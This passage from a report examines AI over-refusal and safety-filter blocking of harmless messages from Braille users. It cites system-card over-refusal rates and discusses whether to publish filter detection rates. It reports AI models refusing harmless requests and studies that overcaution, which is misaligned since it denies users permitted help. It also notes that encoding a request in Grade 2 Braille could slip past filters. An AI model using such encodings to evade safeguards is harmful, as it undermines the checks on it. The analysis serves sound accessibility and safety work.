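A limited search found no system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, that gives such figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does report a related test, which used harmless requests on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests through the programming interface and 0.34 percent in Anthropic's app.

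Those rates combine all the languages and subjects. Anthropic also ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes, so the rates measure refusals by the model, not blocks by the filter. A Braille user could therefore face many blocks even when the model's published over-refusal rate is zero. Anthropic already runs the same kinds of test in seven languages, so it could add Braille and phonetic spelling and repeat the tests with the filters on.

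OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. The claim covers harmless requests in general, so a Braille reader can infer little from it about whether their own messages will be refused.

Companies have one good reason to withhold exact detection rates. If a company published that its filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests in print but 40 percent in Grade 2 Braille, attackers would know which form to use. The company could give the rates to an independent auditor and publish them after fixing the weakness. False-positive rates, which cover harmless messages the filter blocks, are less sensitive because they don't show which harmful messages it misses.
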